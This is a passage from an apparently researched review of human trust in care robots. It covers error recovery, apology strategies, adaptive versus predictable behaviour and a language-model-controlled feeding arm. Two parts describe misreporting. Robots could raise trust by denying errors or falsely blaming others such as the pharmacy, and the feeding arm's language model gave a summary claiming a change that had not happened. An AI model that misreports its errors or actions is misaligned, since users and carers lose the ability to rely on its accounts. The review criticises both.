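People who saw the robot make the error rated their trust at 3.12 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale, compared with 3.67 for those who didn't. The paper reports no statistical test of this difference, so calling it "significant" goes too far. With so few participants, the published spread of scores is compatible with anything from a fall in trust of about 1.5 points to a small rise.

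The study offers little evidence that people liked being touched. Only three of the seven people who met the warm robot took its hand, and one of them, a man of 67, complained about its hard, cold fingers. One woman did not take it because of Covid. Two judges watched the videos and rated people's attitudes as positive, neutral or negative, but the study had no questionnaire on liking. Among people who saw no error, the judges rated two of three as positive towards the warm robot and one of four as positive towards the cold one. Among those who saw the error, half were rated positive towards each version.

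The warm robot's high score when it made no error is also fragile. The mean, median and spread imply that its three users gave it 3.5, 3.83 and 5.0, so the single 5.0 accounts for most of its lead.

The effect of warmth is hard to isolate because the warm robot also apologised more fully and mentioned its mistake again at the end. Both versions corrected themselves within moments, and the labels made the error easy to spot. At home, a woman with two similar white tablets and no labelled cups might never notice the error, and the study did not test how finding out a week later would affect her trust.

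### How trust moves with experience

The Plymouth participants rated NAO once, after a few minutes. Someone who has a reminder robot at home would judge its first mistake against weeks of correct reminders. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a simple model of this process. It keeps two running totals for each person, *a* and *b*, and predicts:

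trust = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The starting totals represent the person's attitude before the robot has done anything. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The amounts differ from person to person, but for most people in Guo and Yang's data, a failure added more than a success did. Together, *a* and *b* define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. The formula gives the average of that distribution.

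Suppose a woman starts with *a* and *b* both at 2, a correct reminder adds 1 to *a*, and a wrong one adds 3 to *b*. These weights are only illustrative.

| What has happened | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 1 failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Another failure | 30 | 8 | 0.79 |

One mistake wipes out more than a third of the trust gained from ten correct reminders, and recovering it takes 18 more correct reminders. It takes that many because *a* was six times *b* before the failure, so when the failure adds 3 to *b*, *a* has to grow by 18 to restore the ratio. If the robot had failed on its first day, trust would have dropped further, from 0.50 to 0.29, but three correct reminders would have restored it.

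Recovery from the failure in the table would take 18 days if the robot gave one reminder a day. Guo and Yang's example is a home robot that reminds an older person of a monthly medical check-up and fails to notice that the doctor has moved the appointment. With one reminder a month, recovery would take a year and a half.

The table also shows that a later failure lowers trust less, because the totals have grown. Over many interactions, trust settles at a level that depends on the robot's reliability and the two weights. If the robot is right 95% of the time, trust in this example settles at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 3 × 0.05), or about 0.86. With equal weights, it would settle at 0.95. People who give failures more weight therefore end up with a trust score below the robot's success rate. This can be reasonable, since a wrong tablet can do more harm than a correct reminder does good.

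Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people, with an average age of 24, who supervised four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model started from values typical of the other participants and adjusted them to each person's reports. Using each person's first ten reports and then one report every ten trials, it predicted trust with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xu's OPTIMo had an error of 0.14 on the same data, but Guo and Yang had to run it without its main source of evidence, a record of when people intervened.

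The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust rose and fell in ways it could not predict, and four people almost always reported very low trust. A reminder robot might never gain the trust of people like these four, however punctual it was.

The model's most serious omission for medical care is the severity of an error. It would count a reminder that comes ten minutes late as one failure, the same as a double dose of a blood thinner. One could extend the model by giving worse errors a larger weight. If a dangerous mistake added 10 to *b* in the example instead of 3, trust would fall from 0.86 to 0.50, and recovery would take 60 successes. But the drone data provide no basis for choosing such weights.

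The model also does not account for the order of events. Twenty-eight successes and one failure produce a trust level of 0.86 whether the failure happened yesterday or on the first day, though the timing would probably matter to most people. The model further assumes that people find out immediately whether the robot succeeded, but someone who takes the wrong tablet and feels fine would count that as a success.

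Guo and Yang list another assumption, that the robot's ability stays constant. A robot that adapts to its user violates this assumption. For example, if a robot follows a fixed reminder schedule in May and begins to set its own reminder times in June, its record in May is poor evidence of how well it will set them. A user who trusts the robot because of that record could be overtrusting it.

The type of failure also matters, even when the outcome is equally bad. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, people bet two dollars of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence in it into a score from −5 to +5.

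The average score fell by 3.40 when the gripper failed to open and pushed the bottle, and by 2.46 when the arm froze for 15 seconds. It fell by only 0.67 when the robot smoothly threw away a stapler instead, and barely changed when the robot threw away a reusable flask. Of the people who saw the flask go into the bin, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. After correction for multiple tests, there was only weak evidence that the types of failure affected the score differently. The experiment also put nobody's health at stake.

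NAO made its error smoothly. If people react to tablets as they did to bottles, a robot that confidently hands over the wrong tablet may lose less trust than one that fumbles with the right tablet, even though the confident robot is far more dangerous.

### What an apology can repair

In Guo and Yang's model, only further successes can raise trust. Violette and colleagues' participants behaved much like this. They went back to betting on the robot after seeing it succeed, even though it had not apologised. Most research on trust repair, however, has focused on what a robot should say.

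*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* describes a December 2025 experiment in which 30 students built a wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen. The robot fetched bricks in one task and counted those left in storage in the other. In each task, it first succeeded and showed a happy face, then later failed, showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust in the robot out of 100 after each step.

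| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The paper gives these percentages but no standardised effect sizes for the repair. More importantly, every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it, as the annoyance wore off or because people were answering the same questions again.

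The apology mainly improved ratings of the robot's manner. In the brick-fetching task, scores for being friendly, supportive and communicative returned to the high 70s, while scores for competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. This difference is fairly sensible, since an apology shows that the robot has detected the error but not that it has fixed the cause.

After the robot's first failure and apology, 90% of participants said they would give it another similar task. After the second, only 63% did, a drop of eight people, even though ratings had recovered almost as well as the first time. A researcher who looked only at the ratings might have concluded that the apology was still working.

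Studies that include a group in which the robot does not try to repair trust give a better estimate of how much repair helps. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan combined 22 such studies with 3,763 participants. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

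Repeated failures make trust even harder to repair. In an earlier experiment, Esterwood and Robert had a robot make three mistakes and tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises. None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). Esterwood told the World Economic Forum (2023) that robots need to be sure they have mastered a task before they try to win trust back, or they may lose it for good. For example, a reminder robot that keeps apologising for the same scheduling fault may permanently lose its user's trust.

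*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than when it had used a simpler way to repair trust. A robot should therefore not promise to get every future dose right unless its makers have found and corrected the fault.

The evidence on denial is contradictory. *WSM-Aware HRI* also describes conditions in which denying a mistake was worse than not trying to repair trust, and *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation. But in the game used for *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denial repaired trust, as did justifying the mistake and promising to do better. Even if denial worked reliably, it would be a bad strategy for a medication robot, because someone who believes that no error occurred has no reason to ring the pharmacist.

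The same objection applies to convenient excuses. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which a robot departed from people's instructions and then explained why. Blaming outside factors restored the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least. A company that tuned its care robot to maximise trust scores might therefore end up with a robot that wrongly blames others, such as the pharmacy, for its own medication errors.

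Compensation looks more promising, because it gives the user something besides words. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let people down. Compensation was the most effective repair, both for trust and for willingness to work with the robot again. It isn't obvious what would compensate for a wrong tablet. Alerting a nurse and checking the rest of the day's doses might come closest, and would be useful even if they had no effect on trust.

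The most relevant result for robots that personalise their behaviour may come from *Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice* (2025), in which explaining an error repaired people's view of a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but explaining a deliberate choice repaired only their view of its ability. If a robot misses the eight o'clock reminder because its clock was wrong, an explanation may be enough. If it moved the reminder on purpose and explains why, its user may accept that it is competent but still resent that it decided for her. Asking her first would avoid the need to repair her trust.

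### Repairs that change what people do

Much of this evidence is ratings or statements about future willingness, which are not the same as reliance. In the game with different robot voices, people's behaviour showed more trust in a modern synthetic voice than in the robot's default one, but their questionnaire answers showed the opposite. A repair that improves ratings may therefore not change how much people rely on the robot, and vice versa.

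Timing is one aspect of trust repair that has affected people's behaviour. *When Robots Say No* summarises work by Paul Robinette and colleagues in which a robot that had guided people badly tried to regain their trust. More people followed the robot if it made this attempt when they next had to decide whether to follow it, rather than right after the failure. An apology made right after a medication error may likewise have lost its effect by the next day's reminder. The robot still has to correct a wrong instruction at once, before the user takes the medication, but it could save its explanation for the next dose, when the user has to decide whether to rely on it again.

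The effect of a repair also varies with the person. *Would You Trust Me Now?* found that people with a general tendency to trust were more receptive to apologies. In the brick experiment, the five participants who had been most pessimistic about robots trusted the robot even less after its first apology. Some explained that on a noisy building site with little time, they would rather the robot act immediately than express regret. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their responses suggest that an apology designed for the average user could reduce a sceptical user's trust.

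Researchers do not yet know how much trust repair depends on the severity of an error. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, have designed an experiment to compare ordinary and humorous apologies after both minor and serious errors. They expect humour to help after minor errors but to lose that advantage, or even do harm, after serious ones. The experiment will take place online in a simulated warehouse, so even clear results would need further testing before anyone applied them to medication errors.

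### Following a robot that is wrong

After a robot makes a medication error, a lower level of trust may match its reliability better than the earlier level, which its makers may want to restore. A user who notices the mistake and keeps obeying the robot could be in more danger than one who trusts it less.

Two older experiments made researchers take this danger seriously. In 2015, Maha Salem and colleagues invited people to a house where a companion robot behaved either correctly or faultily. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away someone's unopened letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot. People who had seen the faulty behaviour rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they did as it asked. The request itself mattered more, including whether they could undo the result.

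A year later, Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room and then staged a fire alarm with smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot during the alarm, although it had guided half of them badly minutes before. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

As in Pepper's escape-room experiment, these participants may have trusted the university more than the robot. But a patient who trusts a robot because they trust the hospital is no safer if the robot is wrong.

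The Plymouth pill study cannot show whether older people would act on a wrong instruction, because nobody was allowed to take a pill. Masala and Giorgi describe another study, more relevant to medical advice, in which a robot either gave older adults information about supplements or recommended particular ones. Trust stayed stable with both kinds of advice. But those who had only received information trusted the robot less about medicines, while those who had received recommendations still trusted it, even about medicines for more severe conditions.

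Masala and Giorgi suggest that recommending something makes a robot seem more expert. If so, this is worrying, because recommending a vitamin is no evidence that the robot knows more or that it can choose a medicine. The people who received plain information were more cautious about trusting the robot with a riskier task, and their caution was arguably better calibrated. But the study measured trust in advice, so it doesn't show that anyone would have taken the medicine.

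### Looking competent

A later experiment in the same Plymouth laboratory examined how people recognise competence. In *Older Adults' Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions*, Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025) asked 23 healthy adults aged 60 to 80 to play a word game with two robots at once, NAO and a small wheeled robot called Buddy. Each player had to name a city, an animal and an object beginning with a given letter.

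One robot always answered correctly, often with unusual words, and corrected the other's mistakes. The second robot admitted its mistakes, which included offering "Pucharest" as a city beginning with P. NAO was the accurate robot for about half the participants and Buddy for the rest, so a preference for one robot's looks could not explain the overall result.

People trusted the accurate robot more, both for entertainment and for mental exercises, but this difference appeared only in a statistical model that allowed each person to respond differently to the two robots, not in a simpler one. Ratings of qualities such as reliability and competence also did not differ significantly straight after the game. These results weaken the evidence that accuracy raised trust.

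The participants then chose one robot to lead them through a breathing exercise. Thirteen picked the accurate one and ten picked the one that made mistakes. Of those ten, five said they trusted it more than the accurate robot, and three thought it was more intelligent. One person chose it "Because he gets it wrong sometimes". Others went by appearance, and one called the accurate robot patronising. That robot had also corrected the other robot in front of everyone, so it is hard to know whether people were reacting to its accuracy or to the way it made the correction.

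Preferring a robot that makes mistakes is harmless in a word game, where users can easily check an answer, such as whether Bucharest begins with B. Drug schedules are harder to check. If a robot admits its mistakes charmingly, users may trust it more because of errors that should make them cautious. They may also trust a robot because it has a large vocabulary, which is unrelated to how well it handles medicines.

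Trust does seem to spread in this way. After the word game and the breathing exercise, participants were significantly more willing to use robots for medicine prescriptions than before. Trust in the accurate robot for mental well-being was also strongly correlated (0.89) with willingness to use it for medicines. The study had no comparison group that skipped the session, and the increase might not appear in newcomers, because 16 of the 23 participants had already met the laboratory's robots. Still, willingness rose even though neither robot had handled any medicine and participants had learned only how well the robots could play a word game and guide their breathing.

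## Fixed scripts compared with adaptive behaviour

A robot that adapts may suit its user better than one that follows a fixed script, but it may also be harder to predict. Three experiments directly compared fixed and variable behaviour, and their results differed. People trusted a robot stretching coach slightly less when it adapted, but they trusted a robot puzzle partner much more when it adapted. In the third experiment, autistic children increasingly looked away from a robot that kept varying its behaviour.

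### A stretching coach that makes suggestions

*StretchBot* (Vogelgesang, Soltani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that coaches people through three stretches: raising the arms, touching the toes and leaning to each side. A camera tracks the person's joints, and fixed geometric rules determine whether each pose is correct. For example, a side lean is correct when the trunk tilts by more than 15 degrees, and the person has to hold it for five seconds.

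The adaptive part works on top of this routine. When the person sends the robot a message, the software combines it with a list of nearby objects and a record of progress through the exercises. It then looks up related facts in a knowledge graph, a hand-built network of links such as "fatigue" to "drink water" and "pain" to "stop exercise". A language model receives all this and chooses a command: move to the next exercise, point to an object or stop the routine. After a further check of format and tone, the robot acts. If someone says she is tired and a water bottle is on the table, the arm may point to the bottle while the robot suggests a drink.

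Three adults tried a scripted version and the adaptive one in a laboratory, in random order, with a two-minute break between sessions. Each session lasted eight to ten minutes. Participants rated each version from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Scripted | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Comfort | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Adaptability | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| Trust | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Naturalness | 3.33 | 3.00 |
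| Relevance of objects it pointed to | 1.33 | 4.67 |

A comparison with three participants is too small to settle whether adaptation reduces trust. If participants gave whole-number ratings, the published averages and spreads imply trust scores of 3, 3 and 4 for the script and 2, 2 and 4 for the adaptive version, a total difference of two points. Even if all three had trusted the script more, a unanimous result would occur by chance one time in four, just as it would with three coin tosses.

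The adaptive version also differed in ways unrelated to predictability. It sometimes took three to ten seconds to respond, partly because of the extra check, and its suggestions gave people more decisions to make. Two participants preferred the script, which they found smoother, more predictable and less mentally tiring. The third preferred the adaptive version because it seemed more attentive. Vogelgesang and colleagues suggest that predictability may have supported trust in the script, but the adaptive version's slow replies could also explain the scores.

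They recommend that such robots follow a smooth script by default and adapt only when there is a clear benefit, with safety rules that never change. They also propose letting users customise how much the robot adapts by switching between a more scripted and a more adaptive mode, which might have satisfied all three participants.

### A puzzle partner that offers help

In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, a pilot study published in March 2026, Shauna Heron and Meng Cheng Lau found a difference in the opposite direction. Each participant was alone in a room with Misty, a small mobile robot, and had to work out who had taken another robot and where it was. Misty had access to the identity of the culprit, one of 24 suspects, but could answer only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the culprit wore a hat. Participants then searched technical logs to find the missing robot. Misty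 could give general advice about the logs but did not have the missing robot's location.

One group worked with a neutral version of the Misty robot that answered questions and, after a long silence, said it was ready for the next one. The other group had a responsive version that offered help unprompted when it inferred that someone was hesitating, frustrated or stuck. For example, it might acknowledge the person's frustration and suggest reasoning through the problem together. Neither version had a hidden human operator, so people dealt with real delays and misheard questions.

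Twenty-nine people completed a session, 16 with the responsive robot and 13 with the neutral one. Several others signed up but did not come, and their replacements took the next free slot without a new random assignment. Heron and Lau found no significant differences between the groups at the start, although more of the neutral group had experience with robots (7 of 13, compared with 4 of 16). They excluded five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges, which left 24 people in the main analysis.

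| Measure | Responsive (14 people) | Neutral (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration scale, out of 100 | 67 | 39 |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI, out of 100 | 77 | 59 |
| Overall task accuracy | 66% | 60% |
| Found the right suspect | 64% | 30% |

Only the differences in trust, not accuracy, were statistically significant. After adjustment for people's attitudes to robots and whether English was their first language, the responsive robot's trust advantage fell from 28 and 18 points to about 16 and 14. More people found the right suspect with the responsive robot's help, and if a larger study confirmed this, some of the extra trust would be deserved. But people's trust scores did not correlate significantly with how well they did, so the scores are weak evidence of calibrated trust.

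It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from adapting to people's feelings. The responsive robot gave encouragement in 36% of exchanges and used words such as "we" and "let's" in 42%, compared with 0% and 5% for the neutral one. It also gave helpful guidance more often. On average, its logs recorded less than one frustrated response per session, yet it expressed empathy about four times per session. People may have trusted it mainly because it was friendlier and more helpful throughout.

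People trusted the responsive robot more than the neutral one, even though it took about a fifth longer to reply. Slower replies therefore do not always lower trust, at least when the replies are useful, and may not fully explain the StretchBot scores.

Failures of speech recognition reduced the responsive robot's advantage. When Heron and Lau included all 29 sessions, the estimated difference fell to about 7 points on each scale, and the data no longer ruled out a difference of zero. A robot cannot adapt to what people say if it cannot recognise their words. In the failed sessions, the responsive robot kept offering help, but this did not reliably restart the conversation. Heron and Lau suggest that these offers may have made the task more tiring than it was with the more restrained neutral robot.

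The researchers also tested whether the advantage shrank steadily as more exchanges broke down. It probably did on the industrial scale, which is closer to a feeling of ease or unease, but the estimated probability was only 76%. There was no clear pattern on the other scale. Almost a quarter of exchanges broke down even in the sessions kept in the analysis, and a care robot would presumably have more breakdowns with someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke.

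The participants were members of a university community, not care recipients, and 18 of the 27 who gave their age were under 35. Their task was to find an imaginary thief, and failing had no consequences for their health. They also met Misty only once, for about 25 minutes, so they had little time to learn a pattern in its behaviour that its adaptations could disrupt.

### A robot that never repeats itself

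Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues varied predictability itself in *Predictable Robots for Autistic Children* (2021), which neither of the previous experiments set out to do. They studied 24 autistic children who were learning social skills with a robot. Autistic people often prefer predictable surroundings. According to the University of Twente's *Robots for autistic children*, a summary of Schadenberg's doctoral research, the discomfort of unpredictability can prevent children from being ready to learn.

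*People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*, a review of this field, describes how researchers made a robot less predictable by varying its words, intonation and movements. The less predictable robot never performed the same behaviour in two consecutive sessions.

The children kept taking part in the activity even when the robot was less predictable. Over time, however, they looked less at the places that mattered for the activity and looked away more. Recording only whether the children joined in would have missed this change. Schadenberg and colleagues warn that it could impair learning, especially in tasks where children have to watch something, but they call their evidence preliminary. Participation also varied with the severity of a child's autistic features and how well the child could speak.

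The review interprets looking away as a way of coping with anxiety about what the robot will do next. That is plausible, but a child may also look away out of boredom. The experiment also measured visual attention rather than trust, so it does not show that the children trusted the variable robot less.

More importantly, the robot varied its behaviour without responding to the child. This made it less predictable but no better suited to the individual, so the experiment tested variation rather than adaptation. The same review describes another study in which children showed more social behaviour with a robot that responded to what they did than with one that responded at random. Both robots' behaviour changed, but children could learn a link between their own actions and the robot's only with the responsive one.

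Familiar activities may also help. In *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy*, children's engagement and gaze lasted longer in sessions with familiar activities than in sessions with unfamiliar ones. But the familiar activities were also ones each child liked, so familiarity alone may not explain the result.

People also judge a robot by whether they can see why it acted. Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues tested this with videos in *I See What You Did There*. When viewers could not see what a robot was responding to, they rated it as more unpredictable and less competent. This perceived unpredictability partly accounted for the lower competence ratings. The researchers suggest that a robot should detect when a person may have missed the cause and add an action that makes its response predictable, such as turning towards a ringing phone before telling someone about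 the call.

Some unpredictability may be desirable in social robots, because it can keep people engaged and encourage them to think of the robot as having a mind. For example, someone might enjoy a companion robot that tells a different story each evening, but still want it to be predictable about their medication.

### Predictable and legible movement

A robot can move exactly as expected and still leave people unsure what it is trying to do. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Experiments in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) had already shown that the two properties can conflict.

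The mathematics starts with a cost, *C*, which represents what the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost:

predictable path to *G* = the path from the start to *G* that minimises *C*(path)

Any other path gets a predictability score of exp(−*C*(path)), so the score falls exponentially as the cost rises.

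For legibility, the robot estimates how likely an observer would think each possible goal *G* is after seeing part of the movement:

P(*G* | path so far) = P(*G*) × exp(−cost so far − lowest cost from here to *G*) ÷ exp(−lowest cost from start to *G*) ÷ *Z*

P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and *Z* makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. A goal becomes more likely when the movement so far would be an efficient way of reaching it. The most legible path maximises the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

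legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time *t*) × *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger at the beginning, because an early clue is more useful than a late one.

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a box of tablets that stands 20 cm to the right of a mug. Its hand starts 41 cm from each object, both seem equally likely goals, and every 10 cm of travel adds a penalty of one unit. If the hand goes straight towards the box, halfway there it is about 20 cm from the box and 25 cm from the mug. The penalties that are the same for both objects cancel out, so the probability that the box is the goal is exp(−2) ÷ (exp(−2) + exp(−2.5)), or 62%.

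If the hand instead swings out to the right, so that at a similar stage it is still 20 cm from the box but 30 cm from the mug, the probability rises to exp(−2) ÷ (exp(−2) + exp(−3)), or 73%. The detour adds about 2 cm, which lowers the predictability score by about 18%. It would let someone who did not know that the robot was fetching the tablets find out sooner, but someone who already knew might wonder why it did not reach straight for them.

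Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction online with 432 people, who watched a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. Some people rated how well the movement matched the path they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Overall, the direct path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and the exaggerated path led to quicker correct guesses, but both effects were small.

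HERB was an exception, because people did not find its direct path more predictable. In a follow-up, five people each expected something different. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, one thought it would be more careful than a human, one expected it to move one joint at a time, one expected it to grasp the object from above, and one expected it to push against the other object. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the particular person watching it. Personalisation can therefore make a robot more predictable if the robot uses what it knows about a person to match their expectations.

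Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that moderate detours made a robot's goal clearer, but larger ones confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. They therefore limit how inefficient the path can be and look for the most legible one within that limit. A legible path can also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, which would be a serious drawback if the obstacle were a patient's arm.

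Clear movement seems to help people work with robots. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task shared by a person and a robot, and raised people's ratings of trust and comfort.

### Changes that a user can foresee

The three comparisons measured different things in different people, but one explanation fits them fairly well. Adaptation makes a robot harder to predict when it breaks a pattern the user has learned, but not necessarily when the user can foresee the rule the robot follows as it changes.

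The robot that Schadenberg and colleagues made less predictable changed its patterns from one session to the next, following no rule that a child could discover. StretchBot's suggestions interrupted a routine that two of its three users would rather have just followed. Misty's users had hardly any established pattern for the robot to disrupt, and most people would expect a partner to offer help when they are stuck. This is an interpretation, since none of the experiments compared foreseeable changes with unforeseeable ones.

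A reminder robot with a fixed script always prompts a woman to take her tablet at eight o'clock, while an adaptive one might move the prompt to 8:40. If the adaptive robot doesn't tell her about the change, she may assume at eight that it has broken, take the tablet on her own, and then take another when it prompts her at 8:40.

A robot that reminds its user ten minutes after she finishes breakfast may do so at 8:20 one day and 9:10 the next, but she can predict each reminder if she knows the rule. A robot can therefore vary its behaviour a great deal and remain predictable, if the user knows what the variation depends on.

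The robot could also keep the old pattern as a signal by chiming at eight and saying that today's reminder will come at 8:40. A broken robot could not do this, so she would know from the chime that it was still working, just as the arm's swing to the right shows which object it is reaching for. The chime would add an interruption. One a day is probably tolerable, but announcing every small adjustment might become as tiring as StretchBot's prompts.

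A robot can follow a fixed rule and still change in ways its user cannot foresee. StretchBot has an optional feature that scores each possible emotion from a person's voice, face and words, takes a weighted average of the three scores and passes the emotion with the highest average to the language model. Suppose a woman sounds exhausted but says she is fine, and the three sources have equal weight. If "tired" scores 0.8 for voice, 0.4 for face and 0 for words, it averages 0.4. If "happy" scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, it averages 0.5, and the robot treats her as happy. She cannot see the scores, so she cannot work out the average. By contrast, she could learn the 15-degree rule for leaning sideways after a few attempts.

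A rule that makes a robot predictable to one person may not help another. Someone with dementia may not remember that a robot's reminder comes after breakfast, or whether she has eaten. A reminder at eight o'clock every day may be better for her, even if a later time would suit her routine. A robot with a good user model might then personalise its behaviour by varying it less. Predictability is harder to maintain when a robot keeps learning, as some therapy robots do over months, because the rule that the user has worked out may change.

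Users do not need to predict everything a robot does. The woman may not mind exactly when the robot speaks if she knows it will always do so before nine and never prompt her twice for the same dose. Limiting how a robot can change its behaviour, which researchers have explored with a feeding arm, could preserve the parts that people depend on.

To test the argument directly, researchers could give everyone the same reminder time for several weeks, then change it and explain the change to only some of them. They could ask both groups when they expect the next reminder, and later stage a harmless failure to see who notices. A user who is used to unexplained silences may keep waiting for a reminder after the robot has stopped working.

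## A feeding arm whose user can change its behaviour

An adaptable robot can stay predictable if its user decides what changes and every change stays within fixed limits. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm of this kind for people who cannot feed themselves. The person eating can ask in ordinary words for the arm to move faster, stay quiet or dip the chicken deeper. The software makes the change only if it falls within limits the engineers chose beforehand.

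The arm sits on a wheelchair or a stand and can pick up a fork, a mug with a straw and a soft wiper. It normally stops just short of the mouth, and the person leans forward to take the bite. If the person cannot lean forward, the arm can put the food inside their mouth. A wrong movement could injure someone's face, so users have good reason to want to know what the arm will do next.

These changes are mostly customisation, since the user specifies each one, although Jenamani and colleagues call them personalisation. FEAST does not learn a person's preferences over time.

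### From a spoken request to a faster arm

FEAST stores each of its skills, such as picking up a bite, as a behaviour tree, which is a program laid out as a branching diagram. Each branch ends in a single step, such as asking for confirmation or lowering the fork, and each step returns success, failure or still running. The branching points use these results to choose the next step. Some run their steps in order and stop if one fails, while others try alternatives until one works. Engineers can read such a tree fairly easily, and software can change one step without rewriting the rest.

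Some steps have settings that users can change. The tree for picking up a bite has three:

| Setting | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Speed | low, medium, high |
| TimeToWaitBeforeAutocontinue | 5 to 100 seconds |
| AskUserForConfirmation | true, false |

If the person eating says, "The robot is too slow right now," the software sends the request to GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, along with the behaviour trees and the required reply format. "Too slow" doesn't name a setting, so the software prompts the model to restate the complaint as a specific setting to change. The model might then propose changing Speed to high in the tree for picking up a bite and in every other tree that has a speed setting.

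An ordinary program then checks that the proposal has the right form and that the steps and settings it names exist. If either check fails, the program sends the error back to the language model for another attempt, up to three times. The program also compares each new value with the permitted ones. "High" is permitted, but "very high" and a three-second wait are not. Values that pass go into the tree. The language model then writes a short summary of what changed and what didn't, which appears on the user's tablet or phone.

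A real request went less smoothly. Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, and Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury, helped design FEAST, tested it at home and are co-authors of the paper. At the first test dinner, Whitneck asked the robot to feed "as fast as you can". According to the summary, the arm would now be faster with drinks and the wiper, but the change had failed for the fork. Whitneck asked how to speed up the fork, got a list of four actions with a speed setting, and made a more specific request. An experimenter still had to explain that speeding up all the tools would require rephrasing the request.

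Users can also add steps to a tree, but only pauses, waits for a gesture, and retractions of the arm. At a shared meal, for example, Whitneck asked for the arm to retract after every bite because it was blocking the view of the other diner. The arm may retract only from positions in which the engineers have tested the movement.

This design should make the arm more predictable, because its settings change only when someone asks. The limits also prevent some surprises, whatever the language model proposes.

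However, the limits apply to each setting separately. The three settings in the table allow 576 combinations, counting only whole seconds. High speed, a five-second wait and no confirmation are each permitted, but a user might find the combination alarming. FEAST has other protections against injury, including force limits, emergency stop buttons and a fork holder that snaps under excessive force, but these do not make the arm's next movement easier to predict.

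### Permitted changes that nobody asked for

A change can pass the check and still be wrong. Whitneck wanted to press a button to tell the arm that a sip was finished, because the arm had been mistaking a forward lean for a nod and leaving too early. The language model applied the button to the fork and the wiper as well, and the change passed the check because every value was permitted. Each tool had the setting Whitneck wanted only after five requests and two questions.

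In that case the summary was accurate, and it revealed the mistake. An occupational therapist who later tested FEAST asked the arm to start delivering a bite without waiting for a signal. According to the summary, the arm would now do this, but the software had only removed a confirmation page, and the arm was still waiting for an open mouth. The same thing happened when the therapist reworded the request. The system gave the right answer only when the therapist asked directly whether the signal was still necessary.

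A misleading summary is arguably worse for trust than no summary, because it gives the user a confident but false expectation. This error was fairly harmless, since the arm waited when it should have moved. It would be more serious if the arm moved towards a user's face when she expected it to wait.

The therapist also asked for the wiper to come within 3 cm of the face, and the check correctly rejected the request. When the therapist asked how close the wiper could come, the system answered 15 cm. But at Whitneck's first dinner, it had accepted 7 cm for all three tools. Either the limits had changed or the answer was wrong. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that a language model writes the explanations and can invent details.

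A list of current settings, copied directly from the behaviour tree, would avoid much of this. It would be duller than a summary, but it could not show a change that hadn't happened.

### What care recipients asked for

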